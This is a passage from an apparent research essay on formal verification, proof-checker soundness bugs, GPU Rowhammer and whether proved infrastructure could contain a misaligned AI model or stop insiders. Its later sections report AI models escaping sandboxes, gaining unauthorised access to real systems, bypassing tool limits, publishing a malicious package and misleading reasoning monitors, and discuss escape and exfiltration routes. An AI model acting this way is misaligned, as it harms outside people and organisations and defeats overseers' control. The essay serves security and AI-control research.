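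So far, fixing has been much slower than finding. By May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported from its open-source scan. Anthropic expected more patches because many of the reports were recent, but some developers had asked it to slow down. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

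The figure of 217 is probably too low, because Anthropic warned in its May update that it can miss fixes that developers release without an advisory. VulnCheck also has its own security products to sell. But even several times as many fixes would leave most of the findings open. Some of the reports are also less useful than they look. VulnCheck found that curl's developers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

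Keles (2026) filed more than 500 bug reports in a month and wondered, in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, whether bugs that billions of users had never encountered mattered much. They may not matter much for ordinary reliability, but their rarity offers little protection against an attacker, who can deliberately look for an input that no normal user would send.

Organisations fix vulnerabilities faster in code they maintain themselves. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product for scanning and patching code, fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. An AI developer with a private serving engine could probably patch that engine quickly too, but it depends on other people for fixes to Linux and GPU drivers.

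A large company can also fall behind on patching. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes a recorded meeting at Microsoft. Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in the company's SharePoint collaboration software in April alone. It found them faster than engineers could patch them, and Microsoft fixed the most dangerous first. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic, warned that attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious one. Microsoft replied that it has long taken this into account.

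Language models could also write the patches, but their patches may be wrong. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on fixing six complicated vulnerabilities. The models seldom fixed every known route to the flaw without also changing what the program did. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Newer models may well do better, but passing a few tests would still be weak evidence that a patch is complete. Proofs would be useful here because a proof checker could reject a patch if the required property were still false for some input.

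Most of the software that a frontier model runs on has no proof of correctness, so searching for bugs is still the only practical option there. Proof is more valuable for the small components that keep tenants separate or protect the weights, because one remaining flaw could expose everything and the code is short enough to verify.

### Using both

Bug finding and proof also improve each other. An informal correctness proof combines the two by looking for bugs while attempting a proof. No proof checker examines the argument, so completing the proof guarantees nothing, but the method is quick and works on code that nobody has formalised. Attempting a formal proof also exposes bugs, as it did in Claude's work on the 123 libraries.

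Property-based testing helps developers prepare for a proof. A developer states a general rule, and a tool tries it on many random inputs. For the copy routine, one rule would be that copying leaves the buffer unchanged beyond the first n bytes. Anthropic has built an agent that infers such rules from a program's documentation, function names and comments, and writes the tests. If a test fails, either the code or the rule is wrong, and developers learn this before anyone spends days on a proof. If the tests pass, developers can give the same rule to a prover as part of the specification.

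Random testing can check the proof tools too. Alive2 checks the changes a compiler makes to a program, and it would be dangerous if it approved an incorrect change. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii generated random functions, altered each one slightly and ran both versions. They kept only the pairs that gave different results for at least one input. If Alive2 accepts one function in such a pair as a correct replacement for the other, Alive2 must have a bug.

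AI bug finders have begun to examine these tools too. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that a frontier model found soundness bugs, which can let a tool accept a false claim, in Rocq, Verus, Z3 and the Rust verifier Kani. The same search found none in ACL2, an older proof assistant.

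## How can a system with a checked proof still be insecure?

In most published failures of verified software, the proof was still valid. The specification didn't match what people wanted, the flaw was in code next to the verified part, or the hardware did something the proof's assumptions ruled out. The proof itself can be worthless if the tool that checked it has a soundness bug, like the ones a model found in Rocq and Verus.

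### Wrong and empty specifications

This specification for the copy routine contains a typing error:

```
copy(source, buffer, n)
requires  n ≤ length(source) and n ≤ length(buffer)
ensures   for every i with 0 ≤ i < 0,
          buffer[i] = source[i]
```

The last 0 should be n. No number is both at least 0 and less than 0, so every program satisfies the postcondition. A routine that did nothing would pass, as would one that filled the buffer with another customer's text. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof for either routine, because the theorem is true.

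In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models produce proofs with a similar weakness. Following a published method, they had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt short programming puzzles ten times each in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against the conditions written into it. They checked whether the programs the verifier accepted had any postcondition, and whether a postcondition referred to a separate specification of the task.

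| Set of puzzles | Attempts Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with a postcondition | Accepted programs tied to a separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

For about nine in ten accepted programs, Dafny had checked things like whether the program would finish, but not whether it gave the right answer. The prompt probably caused this, because its example program has no postcondition, only a list of expected results that Dafny assumes during verification and tests when the program runs. The last column overstates the problem, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. The study covers only one model.

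Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects programs that aren't tied to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs on one set of Rust puzzles failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 on another. Poor specifications seem the most likely cause of these failures, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests could also explain them.

The researchers also tested the specifications directly. A specification for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the result is not negative, which would allow the answer 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. To catch such errors, they turned each postcondition into a small program and ran it on right and wrong answers. Of the 1,316 programs that had a proof and passed their tests, only 535 also passed the checks on their preconditions and postconditions, so more than half had an inadequate specification.

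People make such mistakes too. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes four flaws in the specifications and proofs of libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. One is in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers and later expands them again with this formula, rounding the division down:

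(3329 · x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

Adding half the divisor before dividing rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The specification instead added 1664, which is right for the compression step, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gave 832 instead of 0. The Rust code was correct, so a serious attempt to prove that it met the specification would have exposed the error, but nobody had completed that proof. The mistake would have been harder to find if the same person had made it in both the code and the specification.

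Lahiri points out that software can check a program against a specification, but no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches what the user wants, because the user expresses that informally (*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, 2024). People therefore have to read the specification, and they can also test it.

Engineers can test a specification by planting a bug and checking whether the proof fails. If they delete the line of the copy routine that copies and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require copying. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, ran this test on IronFleet, a verified system that keeps several servers consistent. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's code ensured that each request took effect only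 once. The researchers disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. They also built a tool that makes such changes at random. It needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to rediscover the gap in three functions.

IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include this protection. They added a code comment saying so. An application that relied on the theorem without knowing this could still have gone wrong.

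Planting bugs in the code can expose a requirement missing from the specification only if the code already meets that requirement. If engineers forget an ownership check in both the code and the specification, there is no check to remove, so this method won't find the omission.

Another test detects assumptions that contradict each other, which make any statement provable. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and tries the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory. The project added this check after a case in which a formal theorem looked faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics, even though two of its assumptions could not both be true.

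### Faults at the edge of the proof

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet and two similar research systems, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. They found none in the proved protocols, whereas users of four mature, unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year.

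Several of the shim bugs would matter for AI infrastructure. Verdi erased the old snapshot of its state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at the wrong moment would lose data. Software that saves training checkpoints could make the same mistake. In another case, proved code ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen far behind the others. The proof did not cover memory use, so it did not rule out this failure.

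Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but Chapar sent its updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. When Fonseca and colleagues reported bugs in Chapar, its developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes.

In a more recent case, ten AI agents wrote a compression library, lean-zip, in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, reports that Claude fuzzed the library for 105 million runs and found no memory errors in its Lean code. Claude did find a way to crash lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had verified, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs depend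 on.

The overflow is the more serious flaw because it affected every version of Lean up to then. The theorem also applies only to data that the library itself compressed, but an attacker can send any file.

Kobeissi lists nine flaws in unverified parts of Cryspen's libraries, including one that caused decryption failures in the Signal messenger. Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that bugs are usually found in the unverified code. An older library he worked on, HACL\*, has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Most of the bugs that users reported were in those 1,800 lines.

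The edges of a verified system are small, so testing them thoroughly takes little effort. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the shim layers, specifications and tools that automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Verifying more of the system also helps. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no shim bugs, although three systems are too few to prove a connection.

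### Timing

Cryptographers guard against timing leaks by writing constant-time code, in which neither the choice of branch nor the memory addresses depend on a secret. If p is the public input, s and s′ are two possible secrets, and T is the sequence of branches and addresses, the requirement is

T(p, s) = T(p, s′)

This is noninterference for an observer who can also see T, so engineers can prove it by comparing two runs, as they do for isolation. Bhargavan mentions two tools for assembly code, Jasmin and Vale, that can guarantee that code is free of some kinds of side channel.

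Compilers can turn carefully written constant-time code back into code that branches on a secret. Even CompCert's theorem allows this, because it doesn't cover running time. Cryspen tries to avoid the problem through careful coding, but it doesn't prove that its compiled libraries resist side channels. It asks customers who worry about such attacks to get in touch first, and it plans to work with researchers who analyse compiled programs.

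A proof about the compiled program would still depend on a model of the processor. For instance, if a processor multiplied small numbers faster than large ones, code could satisfy the equation above and still leak secrets through its running time.

Constant time is also a poor fit for a serving engine, which would have to spend as long on a one-word answer as on the longest one it allows. Operators can reduce the leaks in other ways, such as not sharing a cache between customers, but this makes serving slower. The operating system adds more side channels. *Leading items* (2026), from the Linux news site LWN, covers newly reported ones in the page cache, where Linux keeps recently used file data.

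### Memory that changes by itself

The copy routine's postcondition requires all other memory to stay the same. In the model behind the proof, memory changes only when something writes to it. Real memory chips store bits as electrical charge, and reading some rows of cells very rapidly can disturb neighbouring rows and flip their bits. This is called Rowhammer, and researchers had long known that it affects processors' memory.

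Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU. Their attack, GPUHammer, runs as an ordinary user's program on an NVIDIA A6000 and can alter the data of another user who takes turns on the same GPU. *GPUHammer* reports, in its abstract, up to eight flipped bits across four banks of memory. Flipping one bit was enough to cut an image model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A single bit can matter this much when it is part of a number's exponent. In a common 16-bit format, changing one exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

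The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so the chip can detect and repair small errors. Lin and colleagues agreed that this would help but would reduce speed by up to 10 per cent.

Error correction was only a partial defence. In 2026 the same group, with Aditya Rajeev, presented GPUThor, an attack that flips up to 23,500 times as many bits as the original, according to CyberInsider (2026). On several workstation GPUs, it overwhelms error correction and can give an attacker full control of the machine. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* adds that error correction sometimes changed a corrupted value to another wrong value. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack forced the GPU to reset about every two hours, ending every program running on it.

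Large AI data centres are probably less exposed. They mostly use GPUs with HBM, a different type of memory in which the researchers found no flipped bits, according to TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. But the article also relays a report that an attacker may still be able to gain privileges on the A100, a server GPU with the same class of error correction.

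Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the risk from other customers sharing it, but not the risk from untrusted code that the customer runs there. A software proof can't remove that risk either, because the fault is in the hardware, below everything the proof describes. For the same reason, it can't rule out attacks by people with physical access to the hardware.

### Bugs in the proof checker

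If a flaw in a proof checker lets it accept a proof of "false", the checker can be made to accept any claim, including that a serving engine isolates its users, because every statement follows from a contradiction. People using language models found several such flaws in Lean in 2026.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. According to an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof was made with AI assistance and had no marked gaps, but it exploited a bug in Lean's proof checker. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", and the developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

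The bug got past the usual precautions. The July release notes from Lean (2026) state that it worked even against Comparator, the recommended tool for validating proofs that may be dishonest. Nanoda, an independent checker, had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

Re-checking a proof with independent software works well against accidental errors, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. It works less well against someone searching for flaws, who needs to find only one in each checker.

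In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more soundness bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of the bogus proofs. All three bugs require deliberately constructed input, so the developers consider them a danger only when a proof comes from an untrusted source. A mathematician checking their own work therefore faces little risk, but a developer who receives millions of lines of proof from a model is relying on an untrusted source.

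*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle. Lean's developers are encouraging more independent checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test collection, runs each checker on both valid and bad proofs. One experimental checker rejects all 49 bad proofs and accepts 100 of the 102 valid ones. Rejecting a valid proof is less serious than accepting a bad one, because it only wastes time. But even a checker with a perfect score could have flaws that nobody has thought to test for.

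Bugs outside the proof checker can have the same effect. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying an implausibly short proof of the theorem as correct. The cause was a faulty function for cutting up text. According to Lean's release notes, the function's logical definition did not match the version that runs.

### Assumptions that nobody checks

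Engineers can also have a proof assistant list every axiom that a theorem depends on. The list exposes a prover that has assumed what it couldn't prove, but not a flaw in the checker, because a proof that exploits such a flaw needn't rely on any added axioms.

The list also doesn't help if nobody runs the check. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes a lemma in libcrux, which the paper calls CE Labs' library. The lemma states that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit, which is false because twelve bits can hold any value up to 4,095. A checker would have rejected it, but the project's default settings skipped slow files and accepted their claims unchecked, even though its documentation listed this file as fully verified.

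Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification again before his team accepts it. Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's company, found no automated run that included the slow files. The company sells security audits and was in an angry dispute with Cryspen, so its tone warrants a little caution, but it published the relevant lines of code and settings, which anyone can inspect.

IronFleet's build tool had a similar fault in 2017. If the automatic solver crashed, the tool reported that the program had passed. An easy precaution is to occasionally give the whole verification system a false theorem and check that it reports a failure.

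### When one model writes everything

Fonseca and colleagues wrote that the correctness of verification tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary. This is now a practical concern, because one model can write the code, the specification and the proof, and nobody can rule out mistakes or sabotage by that model.

The proof needs less trust than any other output, because the checker tests it. If the checker is sound and the specification is right, people have to trust the code only for behaviour that the specification doesn't cover, such as timing and memory use.

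Only human judgement can establish that the specification describes what people want. Suppose a model writes an isolation theorem whose list of permitted information flows allows "usage statistics" to leave a customer's virtual machine. If the model defines statistics broadly enough to include the text of conversations, the code could send that text out and still have a valid proof, even if the checker has no bugs. AlphaProof Code's gatekeeping would not prevent this if people had approved the specification.

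A model can write a bad specification unintentionally. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. A model produced a well-formed specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. When a faulty program passed verification, the bug had usually misled the model about what to specify. Less often, the specification was merely too weak. Stronger models made fewer formal errors but wrote more complicated specifications, which were harder to assess. These results suggest having people or a separate model write the specification before seeing the code.

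The length of a specification matters because people have to review it. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a serious error in one line out of every 10,000, independently of the other lines. The chance that at least one such error remains after reviewing k lines is

1 − 0.9999ᵏ

For 100 lines this is about 1 per cent. For the 26,000 lines that people have to trust in the Signal proof, it is about 93 per cent. The error rate is invented, and many of those lines describe a processor, so developers can test and reuse them in other projects. But the length of the proof doesn't appear in the formula. A proof of six million lines takes computing time, while a specification of 26,000 lines takes the attention of the few people able to judge it.

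A short theorem can also depend on a long specification. "No customer can learn another customer's data" takes one line, but its meaning depends on the model's definitions of "customer", "learn" and "data". Reviewers have to read those definitions too, which takes skill. In Donaldson's experience, writing specifications is harder than a classic defence of formal methods suggests. He quotes its claim that the mathematics of specifications is easy enough for any practising engineer.

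## Could proved infrastructure contain a misaligned model?

A misaligned model doesn't need to break into a data centre, because its developers already run it there. Gekker and colleagues considered this threat in their agenda, where formal verification ranked ninth in importance. Their experts scored the task of proving that an "unaligned AI" cannot take specific actions, such as copying itself out of the systems that hold it. That task was narrower than its final title suggests.

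Gekker and colleagues argue that AI agents will be too numerous and too fast for people to watch more than a small part of what they do, so an agent could exploit a flaw without anyone noticing. It might do this because training gave it goals that nobody intended, or because someone tampered with its training data. A proof holds whether or not anyone is watching, and it removes a whole class of flaws at once. The researchers accept that proofs can't cover every risk, but they think that securing just the parts that engineers can define precisely would leave an agent much less to exploit, and that AI coding agents could make the work affordable.

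The agenda treats AI attacks on the systems that host the AI as a separate priority. The work under that priority is threat modelling, or working out who might attack and how. An insider, a criminal group, a state or another AI system might direct the AI agent, though most of the work would also apply to a model acting on its own. An agent can have an employee's broad access and act on a scale that defences against employees weren't built for, but it needs a person's help to plug in a USB device or follow someone through a secure door.

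An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some reason to take such attacks seriously. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems inside and outside the company. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same simulations. Another language model generated the result of every action, so the experiment tested whether the model would attempt attacks, not whether it could succeed.

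### How much weight does the ranking deserve?

Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of each proposal from 1 to 5. Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and averaged them. Formal verification scored 35.2. Ten raters would produce that average if three gave it a 5, five a 4 and two a 3. If one of those three had given it a 4 instead, the average would have been 26.2, too low for the top ten, so the exact rank doesn't mean much.

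Seven other experts estimated the effort each proposal would take, and researchers counted the projects already under way. The agenda combines these into one figure:

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))

Formal verification scored 0.03 and threat modelling 0.65, although threat modelling had a lower importance rating, at 29.1. A low score can mean that the work is hard or that many groups are already doing it. The effort estimates are probably too high by now, because language models have made proofs much less work.

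One co-author, Everett Smith, co-founded a company that develops oversight tools for AI agents. The agenda discloses that its recommendation on formal verification could benefit the company, and RAND's independent reviewers had to check for this kind of bias.

### What the theorem would guarantee

Suppose a model can run any code it likes inside a virtual machine, and the operator has listed the effects that this code may have on the outside world. An isolation theorem then has roughly this form:

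for every program M, effects(M) ⊆ permitted effects

The proof assumes nothing about M, so it holds whether a student or a superintelligent model wrote M. Likewise, no caller, however sophisticated, can make the copy routine with a built-in size check write past the end of its buffer. The theorems about AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine are similarly general, because a guest can run any software.

Other defences can weaken as models improve. A search for bugs may leave flaws that only a better searcher would find, and a model's reasoning may mislead a monitor. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a test, Anthropic ran the records of the incident through monitors that read a model's reasoning. The monitors would have missed the attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. A check on who owns a page of memory doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

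The guarantee still depends on the proof's assumptions, and a more capable model may be better at finding where they fail, such as a hardware fault, a side channel or a mistake in the unverified code next to the boundary. The theorem rules out only escapes that exploit flaws in the verified boundary itself.

Gekker and colleagues propose several projects that would extend such guarantees. One is a verified limit on how much data a machine or an agent can send to outside networks. At one gigabyte a day, copying out a 405-billion-parameter model of 810 gigabytes would take more than two years. The specification is little more than a number, which makes this one of the more attractive proposals. But if 1,000 servers each had that allowance, they could send the whole model in less than a day, so the limit would have to apply to their combined traffic. It also wouldn't protect anything small,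 such as a password.

Another project would build a verified mechanism that could let agents share a machine while limiting how fast information passes between them. Developers often keep agents apart by giving each one its own container or computer, which wastes resources. The agenda also suggests verified logs, so that an agent could not delete or alter the record of its actions.

Models also write and rewrite infrastructure software, and a rewrite could introduce a flaw by accident or on purpose. Gekker and colleagues propose tools that prove a new version behaves like the old one and keeps its security properties. Alive2 makes the same kind of comparison for compilers, but on much smaller programs.

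They also point out that containing a developer's own agents is easier in one respect than protecting a cloud customer, because a developer can inspect everything its agents send, while a cloud provider isn't supposed to read its customers' traffic. A verified network could force all of the agents' traffic through an inspection point.

### Access that the operator grants

The agenda suggests sorting AI attacks by whether the agent gains access by exploiting software directly, using developers' credentials or persuading people. A proved boundary helps mainly against the first kind.

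Operators give agents credentials, tools and permission to change code because agents are of little use without them. If an agent may write to a code repository, a verified access-control system will correctly let it save harmful changes as well as useful ones. The danger is greatest when the repository contains the boundary's own settings, because the agent could then widen the list of permitted effects without breaking any rule, and the theorem would still hold for the new list.

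Workshop participants ranked rules for what agents may do third, with a score of 46.0, well above formal verification. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for a single task, instead of all the permissions of the person it works for. They warn that people who have to approve a constant stream of requests will start approving them without reading. They also advise against relying on a second agent as the reviewer, because agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. A proof can ensure that the system enforces these permissions as written, but someone still has to choose them well.

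Permitted outputs are harder to restrict. A model that answers questions has to send out text, which may contain information that its operators wanted to keep in. Software can limit an answer's length or who receives it, but whether the answer contains a secret depends on its meaning, for which nobody has a precise specification. An answer can also do harm after it leaves, for example if someone runs it as a program on an unprotected machine.

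A model may also influence the people around it. If it persuades an administrator to open a network connection, the boundary will let the traffic through as configured. A proof about software cannot cover the administrator's decision, but operators can require several people to approve such a change.

### Did software flaws or granted access matter more?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) offers some evidence about which routes models take. It sorts Claude's actions into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

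The access the model was given appears to have mattered more than software flaws. Only one of the four categories involves exploiting a flaw, and that flaw was apparently in another organisation's system, so a proof about Anthropic's own sandbox would not have covered it. We can't tell how common each kind of action was, because the categories are not a count of cases. But the model could hardly have done any of these things to outside systems without access to the live web.

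The fetch tool case is the closest to an infrastructure problem. A proof could show that such a tool enforces its rules, but it would help only if those rules prohibited what the model did. Otherwise the specification would have the same gap as the tool.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The cutoff will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

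The more serious incidents that Anthropic reported earlier in the year support the same conclusion. In four of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic said in August that the models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything". In the case that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

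The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected its test of Mythos 5 to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

Proving the sandbox's code correct would have prevented none of these incidents, but a proof about the network's configuration might have prevented the four accidental ones. Gekker and colleagues propose that operators state the result they want, such as "agent A can communicate with agent B but not agent C", and that software prove the actual settings produce it. If the testers had required that nothing inside the sandbox be able to reach the internet, this check should have failed before the test began. Anthropic also believes the four incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments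 had been isolated as intended.

At least one escape was clearly of the kind that a proved boundary is meant to prevent, provided the proof covers the vulnerable code. OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Anthropic then reviewed recent internal evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling. It found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden resources outside, although models had exploited several misconfigurations. It has since moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, and it asks unreleased models to try to escape so that engineers can fix the weaknesses they find.

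These cases are a poor guide to what a model would do if it were trying to escape. In the four accidental cases, the models took routes that were already open, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. If those routes were closed, a model trying to escape would have reason to look for flaws, and current models are good at finding them.

Training has reduced the problem but not removed it. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. These rates are far too high for a developer to rely on the model's good behaviour alone, even allowing for Anthropic's doubts about how well the simulation predicts real conduct.

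### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want to use proofs for much more than securing a sandbox. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. The idea appeals because even a vastly superior intelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. Supporters have suggested DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably work only in a given place or for a limited time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a general scheme with a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within that model.

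In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that such proposals promise too much. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used property-based testing tool, and says he likes formal verification. He argues that there are gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality, and that every formal method struggles with them.

Hatfield-Dodds first objects that the weights of even a small language model are far too large for verification tools. This is a problem for proofs about the model, but an isolation proof doesn't involve the weights. He adds that proofs become irrelevant if they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. SF Tensor's proofs about GPU kernels do this, but they still rule out errors in indexing and synchronisation.

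He next objects that reality is partly unknown. He says that proving a DNA sequence is harmless to humans would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Other critics point out that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Defenders of provable safety reply that they don't need the claim being criticised. A synthesiser could be proved to refuse to make certain known pathogens without anyone simulating a human body. This is a good reply, because comparing a sequence with a list is an ordinary job for software. But it concedes a lot, since a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would get through. Infrastructure proofs are limited in the same way, because they can show that a boundary enforces a rule, but people have to judge whether the rule is sufficient.

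Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that a model of the world only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model is accurate. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling. Infrastructure proofs have a milder version of this problem, since they rely on a model of the processor that may be wrong, as Rowhammer shows for memory. But engineers build processors to follow a written specification, can run huge numbers of tests against it, and can restart a machine in a known state, none of which is possible with a human body or a society. Threat modelling also helps developers choose what to prove, so they have good reason to do both.

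Another objection, which applies fully to infrastructure, is that someone has to establish that the machine in the data centre matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden backdoor, manufacturing defect or altered software. Attestation can help with the software, but it relies on the hardware that signs the evidence. A developer containing its own model at least controls the machines and can inspect them, unlike a customer who receives a proof about a remote service.

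Critics also predicted that AI would help with writing proofs long before it helped with modelling the world. The results so far fit that prediction, since people still design or approve most of the important specifications. Faster proving solves only a small part of the problem for a proof about human biology, but it removes what used to be one of the largest obstacles to verifying an OS kernel or a hypervisor.

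Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software. He objects to treating this as a replacement for work on AI safety, and to building only verified tools instead of generally capable AI. He expects such tools to perform worse than machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also points out that a tool that recommends actions becomes an agent once someone connects it to a loop that carries them out. Neither argument counts against verified infrastructure, which runs the general model instead of replacing it. His objection to replacing safety work does apply, because a contained model can still do harm through its permitted outputs.

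Sceptics sometimes compare containing a misaligned model with proved infrastructure to landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to check the software of NASA's Perseverance lander for internal faults, but no proof covered the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of that risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50 per cent to 40 per cent.

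The comparison is fair about what a proof covers, but Mars doesn't search for the weakest part of a spacecraft. A misaligned model might try every route it could find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw in the boundary offers a way out with a probability of 10 per cent, and that all other routes together offer one with a probability of 40 per cent. If these are independent, the chance that at least one route works is

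1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 46 per cent

A perfect proof of the boundary would reduce this to 40 per cent, a modest gain for a lot of work. If the operator has already restricted the model's access so that the other routes offer only a 5 per cent chance, the total is 14.5 per cent. The same proof would then reduce it to 5 per cent, removing about two-thirds of the remaining risk. Developers who give their agents broad access to the internet and to production code would probably gain more by restricting that access first.

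## Could proved infrastructure stop an insider?

Developers can withhold access from a model more easily than from the people who run it. Engineers must change the serving software, administrators must manage encryption keys, and technicians must open the racks. An insider may therefore hold valid credentials, change code before anyone builds it, or reach the hardware.

An isolation theorem covers every program inside the boundary, but it assumes that the boundary on the machine is the one engineers verified. An insider may be able to replace that boundary or change its settings. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and some, such as bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired, need no software flaw.

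### Valid credentials

A verified access-control system will correctly let an authorised administrator copy the weights. The usual remedy is to require two people to approve anything so sensitive. A proof can show that no sequence of requests makes the system act on a single approval, and the specification for this is short and fairly clear.

Suppose that 200 people can reach the weights, and that each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one of them is corrupt is

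1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

The chance that at least two of the 200 people are corrupt is about 1.7 per cent. If the company also cuts the group to 20, that falls to about 0.02 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person's chance of being corrupt is independent of the others'. That is doubtful, because an intelligence service that can place one person may be able to place two. The calculation also assumes that an honest approver notices a bad request.

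Cryptography can enforce the rule without relying on an approval system. To split a key k between two custodians, the company picks a random bit string a of the same length and computes b = k ⊕ a, which flips each bit of k where a has a 1. One custodian keeps a and the other keeps b. Together they can recover the key, because a ⊕ b = k, but either part alone is equally consistent with every possible key. Someone still has to reassemble the key to use it, ideally where neither custodian can copy it.

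### Changing code before it is built

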